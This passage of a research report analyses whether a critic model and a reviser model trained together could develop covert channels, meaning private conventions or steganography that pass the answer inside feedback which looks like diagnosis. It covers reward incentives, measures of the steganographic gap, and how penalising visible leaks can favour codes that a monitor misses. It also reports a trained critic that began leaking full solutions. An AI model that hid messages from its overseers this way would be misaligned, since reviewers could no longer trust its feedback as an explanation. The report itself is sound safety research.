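# Covert answer channels between jointly trained critics and revisers

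## What are critics and revisers, and what does it mean to train them together?

Critique-guided revision is a way to get better answers from language models. One model writes a draft answer to a problem. A second model, the critic, reads the problem and the draft and writes feedback. The reviser, usually the same model that wrote the draft, then reads the feedback and rewrites the draft.

The feedback is ordinary text, so a person can read it to see what the critic objected to. This is useful only if the reviser interprets the text roughly as the person does. If training rewards the critic whenever the reviser succeeds, and also changes the reviser, the two models could in principle develop feedback that looks like diagnosis to an outsider but gives the reviser the answer. How seriously to take that possibility depends on how researchers build and train these pairs.

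Different research groups call the reviser an actor, generator, solver, refiner, reasoner or student, and the critic a teacher, advisor or hinter. The rest of this report uses "reviser" and "critic" for all of them.

### The loop

The critic reads the problem x and the draft y₀ and writes a critique c. The reviser reads x, y₀ and c and writes a revision y₁. A checker then assigns a reward R(y₁), which in mathematics and programming is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This notation is close to that of *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which trained a critic for programming problems. Both models sample their text with some randomness, so the same critique can lead to a correct revision on one try and a wrong one on the next.

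Take a small problem. How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 3? The draft reasons that 50 of them are divisible by 2 and 33 by 3, and gives 50 + 33 = 83. That is wrong, because 6, 12, 18 and so on belong to both groups and the draft has counted them twice. Here are three critiques that a critic might write:

- "Both counts are right, but adding them assumes that the two groups have no members in common."
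- "Sixteen of these numbers are multiples of 6 and you have counted each of them twice. Take them off once."
- "The answer should be 67."

After reading the remark about common members, the reviser still has to recognize that these are the multiples of 6, count them, and subtract. After reading the remark about the sixteen multiples, it only has to subtract. If the critic writes "The answer should be 67", the reviser only has to copy the number, and it learns nothing about the error.

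Open leakage is feedback that states the answer, or a decisive step towards it, in words any reader can see. By that definition, both the sixteen multiples and the bare 67 are open leaks. The line between open leakage and honest help is not sharp, since any useful critique makes the right answer more likely. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws it in much the same place, between a hint to try factoring an expression and a hint that supplies the factors. Plenty of useful feedback falls well short of open leakage. *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) notes that a helpful critique may only name one way to improve the answer.

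### Why the critic's reward comes from the revision

Nobody has a dependable way to score critiques directly, as Xie and colleagues note. They train the critic using the correctness of the revised program as a stand-in for the quality of its critique.

There is decent evidence that the scores people do have miss something. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, first trained a critic by imitation, on about 10,000 filtered examples of critiques with correct verdicts. On problems from a 2025 American mathematics competition it judged drafts correctly 80.6% of the time, against 51.8% for the untrained model judging its own work. Yet the reviser's success rate after reading its feedback was 15.0%, barely above the 14.4% of the original drafts. The critic had learned to say that a solution was wrong without saying anything the reviser could use. Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone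 took the success rate to 18.5%, and a further stage that also rewarded successful revisions took it to 21.2%. (Some of that last step may simply reflect longer training.)

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, found a similar gap in creative writing. They replaced a small critic with larger ones while keeping the draft and the reviser fixed. A judge model that read the critiques on their own rated the larger critics higher, but the revisions hardly improved on average. Using a larger reviser with the same critiques improved the revisions a good deal. A critique's usefulness therefore depends partly on the reviser that reads it, which a score based on the critique alone doesn't measure.

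The critic is therefore commonly rewarded with R(y₁). Akyürek and colleagues did a version of this in 2023, training a small critic on how closely the revised outputs of GPT-3, a model more than 200 times its size, matched reference texts. *Critique-RL* (2025) separates two abilities that such a reward tends to blur: telling right drafts from wrong ones and giving helpful feedback.

The drawback is that this reward does not favour diagnosing the error over handing over the answer. R(y₁) depends on the critique c only through the revision y₁, so the critic receives the same reward whether the reviser reaches 67 by understanding the overlap or by copying 67 from the feedback.

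The reward also credits critiques for improvements they did not cause. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) let models retry olympiad-level mathematics problems up to ten times. Accuracy rose by an average of 20.7 percentage points without feedback and 36.9 with the best available critic for each model. Models could therefore achieve more than half of the larger gain without a critic, which is why Kim and colleagues warn that a better revision does not show that the critique caused it.

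Critics can also be trained with other rewards. *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained critics for programming agents using a judge model's ranking of the critics' guidance by correctness and clarity, and told the critics not to propose concrete actions. The ranking did not depend on whether the agent later succeeded. This removes the direct incentive to hand over a solution, but makes training depend on the judge model's standard of good guidance.

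### Learning from groups of critiques

Most of these critics learn by reinforcement learning: the model samples some text, the text earns a reward, and an update makes well-rewarded text more probable. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For one problem and one draft the critic samples a group of G critiques, the reviser acts on each, and each critique i receives a reward Rᵢ. The algorithm then converts rewards into advantages:

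Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes the words of a critique more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Every critique in the group concerns the same draft and goes to the same reviser, so the group's mean includes whatever the reviser would have gained by simply trying again. Subtracting the mean removes that gain on average.

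We can extend the counting problem by adding an empty critique, "Check your work." In this example, the reviser makes four attempts with each critique, and the reward is the share of attempts that succeed. The success rates are invented for illustration.

| Critique | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "Check your work" | 0.25 | −1.34 |
| The groups have members in common | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| Take off the sixteen multiples of 6 | 0.75 | +0.45 |
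| The answer should be 67 | 1.00 | +1.34 |

The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.28. The accurate diagnosis doubles the reviser's success rate compared with the empty critique, but GRPO still makes it less likely because other critiques in the group earned higher rewards. If all four had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the critic would learn nothing from this problem. Very easy and very hard problems therefore contribute little to training.

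*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic that responded to this incentive. The critic advises a model whose weights are fixed, and it is rewarded only for that model's success. The method worked as hoped on tasks where the model must look up evidence. On step-by-step mathematics, however, after a few hundred training steps the critic increasingly wrote out solutions for the model to follow. The paper reports this in an appendix without counting how many critiques leaked solutions, so the result is better read as reliable evidence that leakage occurred than as a measure of how often.

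Their explanation matches the table. A critique containing a correct solution that the reviser always copies earns the maximum reward of 1, so advice that leaves some chance of failure cannot do better. Its advantage exceeds that of any other critique in the group by (1 − Rᵢ) divided by the standard deviation. For the accurate diagnosis above, the difference is about 1.79. This is open leakage, visible to anyone who reads the feedback, and it required no change in the reviser.

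### Which of the two models changes

Researchers use three arrangements, and the difference between them lies in what happens to the reviser while the critic learns.

With a frozen reviser, training updates only the critic's weights (the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour). Akyürek, Xie, Polezhaev and their respective colleagues all use frozen revisers. This approach takes less computation and suits revisers that a researcher can query but not retrain. The critic can learn which phrasings this reviser responds to, while the reviser still responds to text as it did before training.

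Kim and colleagues alternate updates between the two models. In each round, they hold the reviser fixed and update the critic by GRPO. The updated critic then comments on fresh drafts, the reviser revises them, and a judge selects the revisions that improve on their drafts. These pairs of drafts and improved revisions train the reviser by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred text relative to a rejected one. The DPO step computes the probability of the revision given the problem alone, with no critique in the prompt. The reviser therefore learns to write, without a critique, something closer to what it wrote with one, and gets no direct practice in reading critiques.

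*ProCrit* (2026), a system for multimodal sarcasm detection, also alternates updates between the critic and the reviser, but it does train the reviser on revising with feedback. During the reviser's turn, the frozen critic supplies feedback, the reviser rewrites its drafts using that feedback, and the rewards for those rewrites update the reviser. "Alternating updates" can therefore describe training that includes this step or training that omits it.

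With simultaneous updates, both models learn in the same training step. They may have separate weights, as in HiLL, a method by Xia and colleagues in which one network writes hints and another reads them. A single network may also play both roles. Polezhaev and colleagues cite ICRL, a 2026 method by Lin and colleagues, as a case where one shared model acts as solver and critic. When the weights are shared, each update changes both the writer and the reader of the critique.

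From here on, "joint training" means training the critic and the reviser, either alternately or simultaneously, with rewards that depend on the revised answer. It does not include training a critic with a frozen reviser.

### What the critic knows

An answer-holding critic is given the reference answer or a full solution during training. Researchers allow this because knowing the correct answer makes it far easier to find the mistake in a piece of reasoning. For example, HiLL gives its hint writer a reference solution during training.

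Critics sometimes reveal the answer by design. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method for training a student model with the help of a critic, whose feedback ends with a line stating the reference answer. The paper compares this with a variant that omits the line and also has the critic drop any listed error whose feedback contains the answer when the student's own solution does not. A rule like that catches "the answer should be 67" but would presumably miss advice to subtract the sixteen multiples of 6, because that advice doesn't contain the number 67.

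A critic without the reference answer can leak no more about the answer than it can work out for itself, because its critique depends only on x, y₀ and chance. The critic of Polezhaev and colleagues had no reference answer, but it solved the problems itself. They note that if the critic always supplies a full solution and the other model always reproduces it, training the critic amounts to training a solver. The pair then succeeds only as often as the critic solves problems, and no leak can raise that rate. A critic that has the reference answer is not limited in this way during training, because its prompt contains the correct answer to every problem, including those that neither model could solve.

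A critic that has the answer does not necessarily reveal it. Cupiał and colleagues, without training any models, gave critics either no extra information, the final answer or the full solution, and instructed all of them not to reveal the final answer. In two of the task sets, a judge model flagged leaks in no more than 5% of any critic's replies, with the lowest rates among critics given no extra information.

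On one of those task sets, a collection of linguistic puzzles, giving critics the answer nevertheless raised the revisers' accuracy after ten attempts from 19.5% to 46.3%. Better diagnosis may account for the whole gain, since a critic given the answer can identify which rule the reviser got wrong. Some of the gain may also come from information about the answer that the judge did not recognise as a leak. The experiment was not designed to distinguish these explanations, and the two results cannot be compared directly because the leak audit used a single reviser while the accuracy figures average over several pairs. The models had also not been trained together, so they had no opportunity to develop a shared code.

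## What would count as a covert answer channel, and how much would it have to carry?

The draft in the earlier example counted 83 numbers, but the right answer is 67. A critic can help the reviser in several ways, some of which an outside reader (a person or model that did not train with the pair) cannot see.

"The answer should be 67" openly leaked the answer. The remark that adding the counts "assumes that the two groups have no members in common" is a legitimate hint. It narrows the answer, because shared members put the total below 83, but it gives the same help to any reader who understands it.

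Suppose next that a critic that knows the answers happens to write "check carefully" slightly more often when the answer is odd. A reviser that learns to use this pattern earns both models a little more reward, so joint training can strengthen the pattern and the reviser's response to it. Eventually the reviser can infer that the answer is odd from "Both counts are right, but check carefully whether the groups have members in common." Training never rewarded the pair for hiding anything, but they now share a private convention, which an outsider misses only because they weren't part of the training that formed it.

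Steganography means hiding a message inside text that looks ordinary. It becomes worthwhile for the critic if training also penalises feedback in which a monitor can spot the answer. The critic might then write, "Your two counts are both right. But adding them assumes there's no overlap." These sentences have six and seven words, which could encode the answer 67.

*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) distinguishes hiding known information in other text from carrying out a whole computation inside such text. The paper's models learned to hide known information far more readily, and a critic that already has the answer needs only that skill.

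As a working definition, a critic and reviser have a covert answer channel if the critiques improve the trained reviser's answers more than those of an outside reader of equal ability. This includes private conventions and steganography but excludes open leakage and legitimate hints, which help both readers. The difference must hold across many problems, because a pattern in a single critique, such as sentences of six and seven words, could easily be a coincidence.

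### Why mutual information is not enough

A positive value for the mutual information between critique and answer would show only that the critique was relevant. Mutual information is the average number of bits of uncertainty about the answer that the critique removes, and honest diagnosis removes uncertainty too.

Mutual information is more awkward to use in mathematics, because the problem statement already determines the answer. A reader with unlimited computing power would have no uncertainty left after reading the problem, so given the problem, the mutual information between critique and answer is zero for every critique, even "The answer should be 67". Leaving the problem out doesn't help, because a critique that copied out the problem would then have high mutual information with the answer.

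*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines information by how much a reader with limited abilities can do with a text, which is what matters here. It specifies the class of predictors available to the reader, then measures how much adding the text improves the best prediction within that class. If the class contains every possible predictor, the measure reduces to ordinary mutual information. If the class is restricted, an encrypted message can have high mutual information but be useless to a reader without the key.

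### The steganographic gap

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, build their definition on usable information. A Sender writes a signal Z. A Receiver, who may know the code, and a Sentinel, who does not, each try to produce a response that scores well against some target Y. Both also see a context X. Let V be the class of decoders open to one of these readers, that is, the ways it could turn what it sees into a response. Then:

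U(Y | X) = the highest expected score that any decoder in V reaches from X alone

U(Y | X, Z) = the highest expected score that any decoder in V reaches from X and Z

I(Z → Y | X) = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X)

The last quantity is the reader's gain from the signal. The steganographic gap is the Receiver's gain minus the Sentinel's:

Δ = I_rec − I_sen

Dividing the difference between the Receiver's and Sentinel's gains, I_rec − I_sen, by the Receiver's gain gives the normalised gap, 1 − I_sen / I_rec. This is the share of the signal's usable information that the Receiver can extract but the Sentinel can't.

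Here, the Sender is the critic, Z is the critique c, the Receiver is the trained reviser, and the Sentinel is the outside reader. X is the problem together with the draft, and Y is the correct answer. If a correct revision scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the gap is a difference in accuracy, measured in percentage points.

In the table below, both readers solve the counting problem 25% of the time without feedback. The figures are invented, and each row shows one habit of the critic across many such problems.

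| Critique | Reviser succeeds | Outside reader succeeds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer should be 67" | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| The groups have members in common | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| The same, with "check carefully" for odd answers | 65% | 50% | 15 points |
| The same, with the answer in the word counts | 100% | 50% | 50 points |

The last two critiques contain a sound diagnosis as well as a code. Anwar and colleagues treat this case as a signal with a public part and an encrypted part. If both readers do equally well with the public part, its contribution cancels in the subtraction and the gap equals what the encrypted part adds. This is why the working definition needs an outside reader "of equal ability". Subtracting also solves the problem with honest diagnosis that mutual information could not.

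To check the measure, they trained small models to keep track of a flipped coin while avoiding the words "heads" and "tails". One model wrote "Sun" and "Moon". Another could also use "East" and "West", giving it four code words. When the same model served as Receiver and Sentinel, the normalised gap was about zero. With the four-word model as Receiver, the gap was 0.92 against a Sentinel that had learned no code and 0.29 against the one that used "Sun" and "Moon". The researchers had planted these codes, and each model was reading its own text, so the experiment supports the measure but doesn't show whether a critic and a reviser would invent a code.

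A further result shows that text can be odd without being covert. A model learned to summarise loan applications in a tone that depended on the applicant's nationality, and was penalised for mentioning nationality outright. The summaries helped it predict the loan decision, but they helped the untrained base model at least as much, since any capable model can read tone. Both reached about 88% accuracy. A critic that sounded more cheerful about nearly correct drafts would presumably be using the same sort of open code.

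In the other, Anwar and colleagues enciphered the words in worked solutions but left the digits alone. The result would have been close to gibberish to a person. But the normalised gap on the task of finding the answer never exceeded 0.15, apparently because the Sentinel could read the answer from the numbers.

A zero gap can also mislead if the evaluator leaves something out of X. Suppose a draft has chosen option B and the critic's code means "two options further on", which gives D. If the readers see the critique without the draft, neither can use the code and the gap is zero. Anwar and colleagues prove a general version of this result with a hidden bit S = Y ⊕ W, where W is a random bit and ⊕ gives 1 when its two inputs differ. S alone carries no information about Y, but S and W together determine it. In revision, the draft can serve as W, so both readers must see it.

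### Who is the outside reader?

The gap between the Receiver and an outside reader depends on which outside reader one picks, and it is hard to ensure that this reader is as able as the Receiver. Anwar and colleagues give an example with no hidden code. The signal is a 0 or a 1 plus random noise. The Receiver guesses 1 whenever the signal exceeds one half and is right about 69% of the time. A crude Sentinel, the outside reader, always guesses 1 and is right 50% of the time. The 19-point gap comes entirely from the Sentinel's poor guessing rule.

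Something similar could happen to an honest critic and reviser. A reviser that has practised on thousands of critiques may just have become good at acting on them. Tailoring critiques to the reviser could have the same effect. Kim and colleagues reward a critique only if it names a real weakness, the particular reviser acts on it, and the targeted aspect of the text improves. A critic trained this way should learn what its partner can carry out, and a model with different strengths might gain less from the same plain advice. A positive gap is therefore grounds for suspicion but not proof. Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing several Sentinels, because a gap that persists against very capable ones is better evidence of a code.

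Poor matching can also hide a code. In one of their experiments, a weaker Sentinel started from a lower baseline and so gained more than the Receiver from fully legible text, which made the gap negative. A difference like that could mask a real code of modest size.

The natural standard for comparison is the reviser as it was before joint training. Its general ability is about right, but it may be too good at guessing the habits of the jointly trained reviser. When Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write in a cipher, Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than Sentinels based on the newer GPT-5. They suspect that models in the same family share dispositions that help them decode each other's messages, but they also mention stricter guardrails in the newer models as a possible explanation. If feedback is written so that people can check it, a better standard is a person, or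 a model that approximates what people understand.

The definition must also specify how much effort the outside reader may spend. On the coin task, the gap shrank as the Sentinel was allowed more reasoning, because it more often decoded "Sun" as heads. Whether such a code counts as covert depends on whether the reader is a reviewer skimming the feedback or an analyst who can study it for an afternoon.

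The definition doesn't depend on intent. "Check carefully" counts even if it began as an accident of sampling, and I_rec − I_sen would be the same if a scheming critic had devised it. This seems right for anyone relying on the critique as an explanation, since in either case the reviser is using something the reader can't see. Intent, or at least a reward for concealment, matters more for guessing what the code will look like. An accidental habit may be easy to find once somebody looks, but training against a monitor favours codes that the monitor misses.

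### Counting the bits

Singling out one of N equally likely answers takes log₂ N bits. A four-way multiple-choice question needs 2 bits, and a whole number from 0 to 999 needs about 10. A program needs far more if the critic has to spell it out. Fifty lines with four plausible versions each would take 100 bits.

A critique of a few sentences has room to encode a short answer in its wording. If the critic can choose between two equivalent wordings, such as "right" and "correct", in ten places, it can send 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different messages, enough for any whole number from 0 to 999.

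The critic doesn't have to send the whole answer. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) points out that mutual information is an average suited to many uses of a channel, so it is a poor guide when a reader gets one message and makes one guess. Min-entropy leakage is a better measure for that case. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) describes it as the logarithm of the factor by which the chance of a correct guess rises. If one bit eliminates two of four options, the chance rises from 25% to 50%, a factor of two, so the leakage is 1 bit.

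There is a ceiling on what b bits can achieve. With b bits the critic can send 2ᵇ different messages. A reviser that received no critique could pick one of these messages at random and act as though the critic had sent it. It would pick the right one with probability 1/2ᵇ. So if p′ is its success rate with the critique and p is the best it can do without one, p must be at least p′/2ᵇ, and therefore:

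p′ ≤ 2ᵇ × p

Each bit can at most double the success rate. The 2019 paper cites a theorem that extends this kind of limit to other ways of scoring a guess, which would include partial credit for a program that passes some of its tests.

Doubling is worth very different amounts on different tasks. These are the success rates of a reviser that would otherwise guess blindly:

| Bits received | Four-way choice | Whole number from 0 to 999 |
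|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 100% | 0.4% |
| 9 | – | 51.2% |
| 10 | – | 100% |

On the multiple-choice question, the first bit raises the chance of a correct guess by 25 percentage points, which could be detectable in a handful of attempts. For the numerical answer, it adds only a tenth of a point. If the reviser made eight attempts per critique, nearly every critique would earn zero reward with or without that bit, so GRPO would have almost nothing to reinforce. A code for blind guesses at large numbers therefore has to be nearly complete before it noticeably raises the reward.

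Few revisers guess blindly, however. One that has understood the overlap but writes 67 or 66 equally often needs only one bit to go from 50% to 100% accuracy, and "check carefully" supplies it. The number of bits a covert channel must carry is therefore better estimated from what the reviser can already do than from the number of possible answers.

Xia and colleagues have a quantity that does this. Their hint reliance compares the log-probability of a correct solution with the hint in the prompt and without it, averaged over the correct solutions that the reviser writes when hinted. They prove that it splits into two parts:

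hint reliance = log(p′ / p) + D

The first part, in base 2, is the number of times the hint doubled the success rate. D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures how far the hint changes which correct solutions the reviser writes, and it is never negative. Hint reliance alone isn't enough to distinguish a code from a plain hint, since both raise p′. Distinguishing them would require comparing the reviser's gain with an outside reader's.

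By the same reasoning, a few bits from the critic could be enough for the reviser to write a correct program. A reviser that already passes the tests on one attempt in sixteen needs at least 4 bits to pass every time, and it might not need many more if it fails because it chooses the wrong algorithm or forgets one case.

Experiments with visible hints suggest that small, well-placed pieces of information often suffice. *H²R* (2026) used chains of three questions in which the last builds on the first two. Across eight models, giving the correct answer to the first question raised accuracy on the third by an average of 5.5 points. Giving the correct answer to the second question, on which the third directly depends, raised it by an average of 8.0 points.

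*Hint Tuning* (2026) gave a model progressively longer stretches of worked reasoning as hints. The model solved 36–50% of problems without a hint and another 23–33% with sparse hints. On roughly 70% of problems, a longer hint didn't reliably help and sometimes turned a success back into a failure. All of these hints were in plain language, so the results show how much partial information helps a reviser, but not whether a critic could learn to conceal it.

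The most exposed tasks are those with an automatic check and a reviser that has already narrowed the answer to a few candidates: multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no verdicts, short numerical answers where the method is right but the last step is shaky, and programs that depend on one design decision. Long proofs that the reviser almost never completes are much less exposed, at least while only a complete proof earns reward. Covert channels are also easier to detect on exposed tasks, because the gap measures how much the hidden information helps, regardless of its volume. A single covert bit on a four-way question can produce a gap of 25 points, which a few hundred questions would reveal.

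## Why would joint training reward a covert channel, and what stands in its way?

If a critic writes "check carefully" slightly more often when the answer is odd, training might strengthen that habit into a code or leave it as noise. The toy model below shows what determines the outcome. Its numbers are invented, so it supports an argument about incentives, not a finding about any trained critic.

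### A model with two answers

In the earlier example, the reviser has narrowed the answer to 66 or 67 and picks each half the time. The critic has the correct answer and can write either "check carefully" or "look again", which suit the draft equally well.

Let a be the probability that the critic matches phrase to answer in one particular way, with "check carefully" for odd answers and "look again" for even ones. Let b be the probability that the reviser reads the phrases that way. The revision is correct if both models follow this code or both reverse it, so the success rate is:

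S = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The gradient for each model is the rate at which success changes as that model alone shifts its habit:

gradient for a = 2b − 1

gradient for b = 2a − 1

Each model's gradient depends only on the other model's habit, and both gradients are zero at a = b = 1/2. At that point the critic chooses its phrases at random and the reviser reads them at random, so neither gains by becoming more systematic alone.

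At a = b = 0.55, both gradients are 0.10. As the critic and reviser shift, each increases the other's gradient, so the growth compounds. The table shows the model's progress from that starting point, with each update moving a habit by a tenth of its gradient.

| Updates | Success if both learn | Success if the reviser is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| 4 | 52.1% | 50.9% |
| 8 | 59.2% | 51.3% |
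| 12 | 89.7% | 51.7% |
| 13 | 100% | 51.8% |
| 45 | 100% | 55.0% |

With the reviser frozen at b = 0.55, the critic's gradient never rises above 0.10. The critic eventually reaches a = 1, but the success rate stops at 55% because the reviser still misreads the phrase 45% of the time.

When both models learn, a much weaker starting correlation only delays the code. The pair needs 35 updates instead of 13 when it starts from a = b = 0.501. If both habits start below one half, the pair learns the opposite code. The habits fall to a = b = 0, where "look again" means odd, and success is again 100%. If the critic leans towards one code and the reviser towards the other, the pair settles on the code with the stronger lean.

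The philosopher David Lewis introduced games of this kind in 1969 to explain how signals acquire conventional meanings. In *Learning to signal* (2009), Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved that simple reward learning is enough to solve the two-answer version. In their model, a sender sees one of two equally likely states and draws a coloured ball from that state's urn, and the colour is the signal. The receiver then guesses the state by drawing a ball from an urn for that signal. If the guess is correct, each player adds another ball of the colour it drew to the urn it drew from. Otherwise, the urns don't change.

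Every urn starts with one ball of each colour, which corresponds to a = b = 1/2. Even so, the share of correct guesses approaches 1 with probability 1, and each of the two codes is equally likely to emerge. The state in which signals mean nothing is an unstable equilibrium, and chance draws are enough to push the players out of it. The theorem concerns the limit of endless play, so it doesn't show whether a code would form within a training run of ordinary length.

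Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, found a similar difference between fixed and learning partners in a toy game where agents chose whether to contribute to a shared solution and acting alone brought more reward in the short run. An agent tended to avoid cooperating when its partner was fixed and cooperated 50–70% of the time. Two agents optimised together cooperated far more. This supports the general point about joint learning, but it is not evidence about codes.

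A language model may not start from exactly one half. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) tests for involuntary leakage by giving a model a secret word, telling it not to mention or hint at the word, and having it write a story. A guesser, by default the same model, then tries to identify the word, either freely or from two candidates. A critic that knows the answer and is told not to reveal it is in much the same position as the writer. If knowing the answer affects the critic's wording at all, joint training could amplify that effect.

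### Penalising open leakage

If nothing discourages the critic from stating the answer openly, doing so is easier than using any code, because the reviser doesn't have to learn anything new. Suppose the critic states the answer with probability q and otherwise relies on its choice of phrase. The probability of success is then q + (1 − q)S. The gradient for q is 1 − S, which is 0.50 at the start. The gradient for a is (1 − q)(2b − 1), which is close to zero at the start and shrinks further as q rises. The critic should therefore learn to state the answer long before it learns a code, and a code adds nothing after that.

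A penalty changes the comparison. In the next table, training subtracts 0.6 from the reward whenever the critic states the answer openly.

| What the critic does | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses the error, with no code | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| States the answer | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Uses a half-learned code (a = b = 0.75) | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Uses a complete code | 1.00 | 1.00 |

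Without the penalty for open leaks, a complete code earns only the same reward as stating the answer. The penalty makes stating the answer less rewarding than plain diagnosis, and each improvement in the code then increases the reward. A penalty of 0.3 would be too small to have this effect at first, since open leakage would still earn 0.70. The effect depends on the average penalty across all open leaks, so a monitor that catches half of them needs to penalize each one it catches twice as much.

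Anwar and colleagues describe the same incentive in the reasoning of language models, where training rewards hiding content if it penalises reasoning that would otherwise help with the task. The gradient towards a code exists even without the penalty, but the penalty removes the easier alternative of writing the reasoning openly.

One could instead penalise the reviser's dependence on the critique, however the critique is worded. Xia and colleagues use both kinds of penalty. Their hint writer receives −0.2 for a hint that leaks the answer or a key intermediate computation. For other hints, they multiply the reward by

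exp(−r / 0.3)

where r is hint reliance divided by the length of the solution, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). If r is negative, they treat it as zero.

Without this multiplier, hint reliance rose steadily as the two models trained. With it, reliance stayed low, and the hints became shorter and contained fewer mathematical expressions. The rise shows the reviser depending more on the other model, but it isn't evidence of a code, because the hints written without the multiplier tended to set up the calculation openly.

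In principle, a penalty on dependence covers codes that a monitor would miss. Total hint reliance is at least log(p′/p), so a critique can't raise the success rate without raising reliance, however it is disguised. The same bound applies to honest diagnosis, so the penalty discourages that too, which is a serious drawback if the reviser will work with a critic after training. Xia and colleagues avoid this problem because they discard the hint writer after training and want the reviser to succeed alone.

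Dividing by length also makes their version weak against short codes. Suppose a code raises the reviser's chance of giving the correct answer from 50% to 100% and changes only its final choice between 66 and 67. Total reliance is log 2, or about 0.69 in natural logarithms. Over a solution of 500 tokens, r is about 0.0014 and the multiplier is 0.995, so the critic loses half a percent of its reward. Xia and colleagues use hints only on problems where all eight of the reviser's attempts have failed, which allows larger jumps. But even a rise from 1% to 50% would reduce the reward by less than 3% if nothing else in the solution changed.

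An honest hint that leads the reviser to try an unfamiliar approach could be penalised more, because the method also counts changes in which correct solutions the reviser writes. It also penalises openly acknowledging the hint. Xia and colleagues noticed that introducing a hint with words like "Here is a hint to help you" raised measured reliance, because the reviser then wrote "Given the hint, ...", which it would be unlikely to write without one. Their penalty is therefore lower when the reviser uses a hint without mentioning it.

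In one of their examples, a hint avoids both penalties without using a private code. The problem asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, which is exactly 25 units long, and the hint mentions a triangle "yielding a result just above 25". The hint evidently passed the check for leaks, since the reviser attempted the problem with it, and one attempt in eight succeeded. This is still an open leak, because any reader can see what the vague wording gives away. A critic trained against a monitor may well learn this kind of vagueness before it learns a private convention.

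### What stands in the way

Noise in the reward makes a code develop more slowly. With b = 0.55, the matching phrase leads to success 55% of the time and the other phrase 45%. It takes about 200 attempts with each phrase before that difference is twice its standard error. With b = 0.51, it takes about 5,000. Both numbers are small for reinforcement learning. The training runs of Xia and colleagues involved 500 steps, each with 128 problems and eight attempts per problem, which makes 512,000 attempts, not counting those made with hints. A short run could still end before a weak pattern stands out from the other differences between critiques. But noise can't reliably prevent a code, because random fluctuations also move the models away from a = b = 1/2.

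A lack of exploration can prevent a covert channel from forming. If the critic always writes "check carefully", the reviser has no variation to learn from, and in one experiment discussed below, a jointly trained speaker settled on nearly constant messages. A reviser that always gives the same answer is an equal obstacle. If 80% of the correct answers are odd, a reviser that always chooses odd is right 80% of the time. Switching to even after "look again" improves its accuracy only if that phrase is more than four times as common with even answers as with odd ones, so a slight correlation doesn't help.

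Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues describe this trap in *Some dynamics of signaling games*, which models populations where more successful strategies spread. When the two states were equally likely, nearly every starting point led to a code. When one state was likelier, some starting points led to receivers that always chose it. Adding random variation in strategies removed the trap for almost all starting points, provided receivers varied at least as much as senders. The trap remained if receivers varied too little compared with senders. By analogy, a code would be most likely to begin on problems where the reviser is undecided and still tries both answers.

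When there are more possible answers, the amount of exploration limits how complete a code becomes. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, extended the urn model to any number of states and signals. They proved that expected success rises on average, but also that the players can settle permanently on a code in which several states share one signal while another state has several signals. One such code achieves 80% of the best possible success. Random errors can help here too. *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* describes simulations in which children learn signals from their parents. Populations got stuck with a partial code less often when learning errors were more frequent. So a critic and reviser might never develop a full code for whole numbers up to 999, but still benefit from one that conveys whether the answer is odd.

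A penalty for drifting from the starting model can prevent a code if it is strong enough. Such penalties usually measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and the original. Write a = 1/2 + u and b = 1/2 + v, and suppose training subtracts β times the drift of each model. Close to the starting point:

gain from the code = 2uv

cost of the drift ≈ 2β(u² + v²)

Since 2uv is never larger than u² + v², the gain can exceed the drift penalty only if β is below 1/2. Any chance correlation then grows into a code until the gain and the penalty balance, at about 75% success for β = 0.4 and almost 100% for β = 0.1, whereas it fades if β is above 1/2. The code needs very little drift because each model has to change only one choice between two phrases or two answers. Park and colleagues include a drift penalty in the reward, while Xia and colleagues switch it off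 for the reviser.

A critic that doesn't know the answer has less information to send. If its guess between the two answers is right with probability k, both gradients are multiplied by 2k − 1 and success can't exceed k. With k = 0.6, the gradients are a fifth as steep and success can't exceed 60%. A code is impossible only if the critic guesses no better than the reviser's coin toss. Giving the critic the reference answer to improve its diagnosis makes k = 1, which also gives a code its full reward.

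Honest diagnosis can also earn most of the available reward, leaving little for a code to add. Suppose plain advice is enough for the reviser to solve a share h of the problems, and it has an even chance on the rest. The average gradient toward a code is then multiplied by 1 − h. With h = 0.9, a complete code could raise the reviser's success rate by at most five percentage points. This slows the development of a code but prevents it only if diagnosis solves every problem. Once diagnosis reliably solves the easier problems, they stop producing GRPO updates, and the remaining updates come from problems on which a code would help. The critic can also use diagnosis and a code together.

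### When the argument goes through

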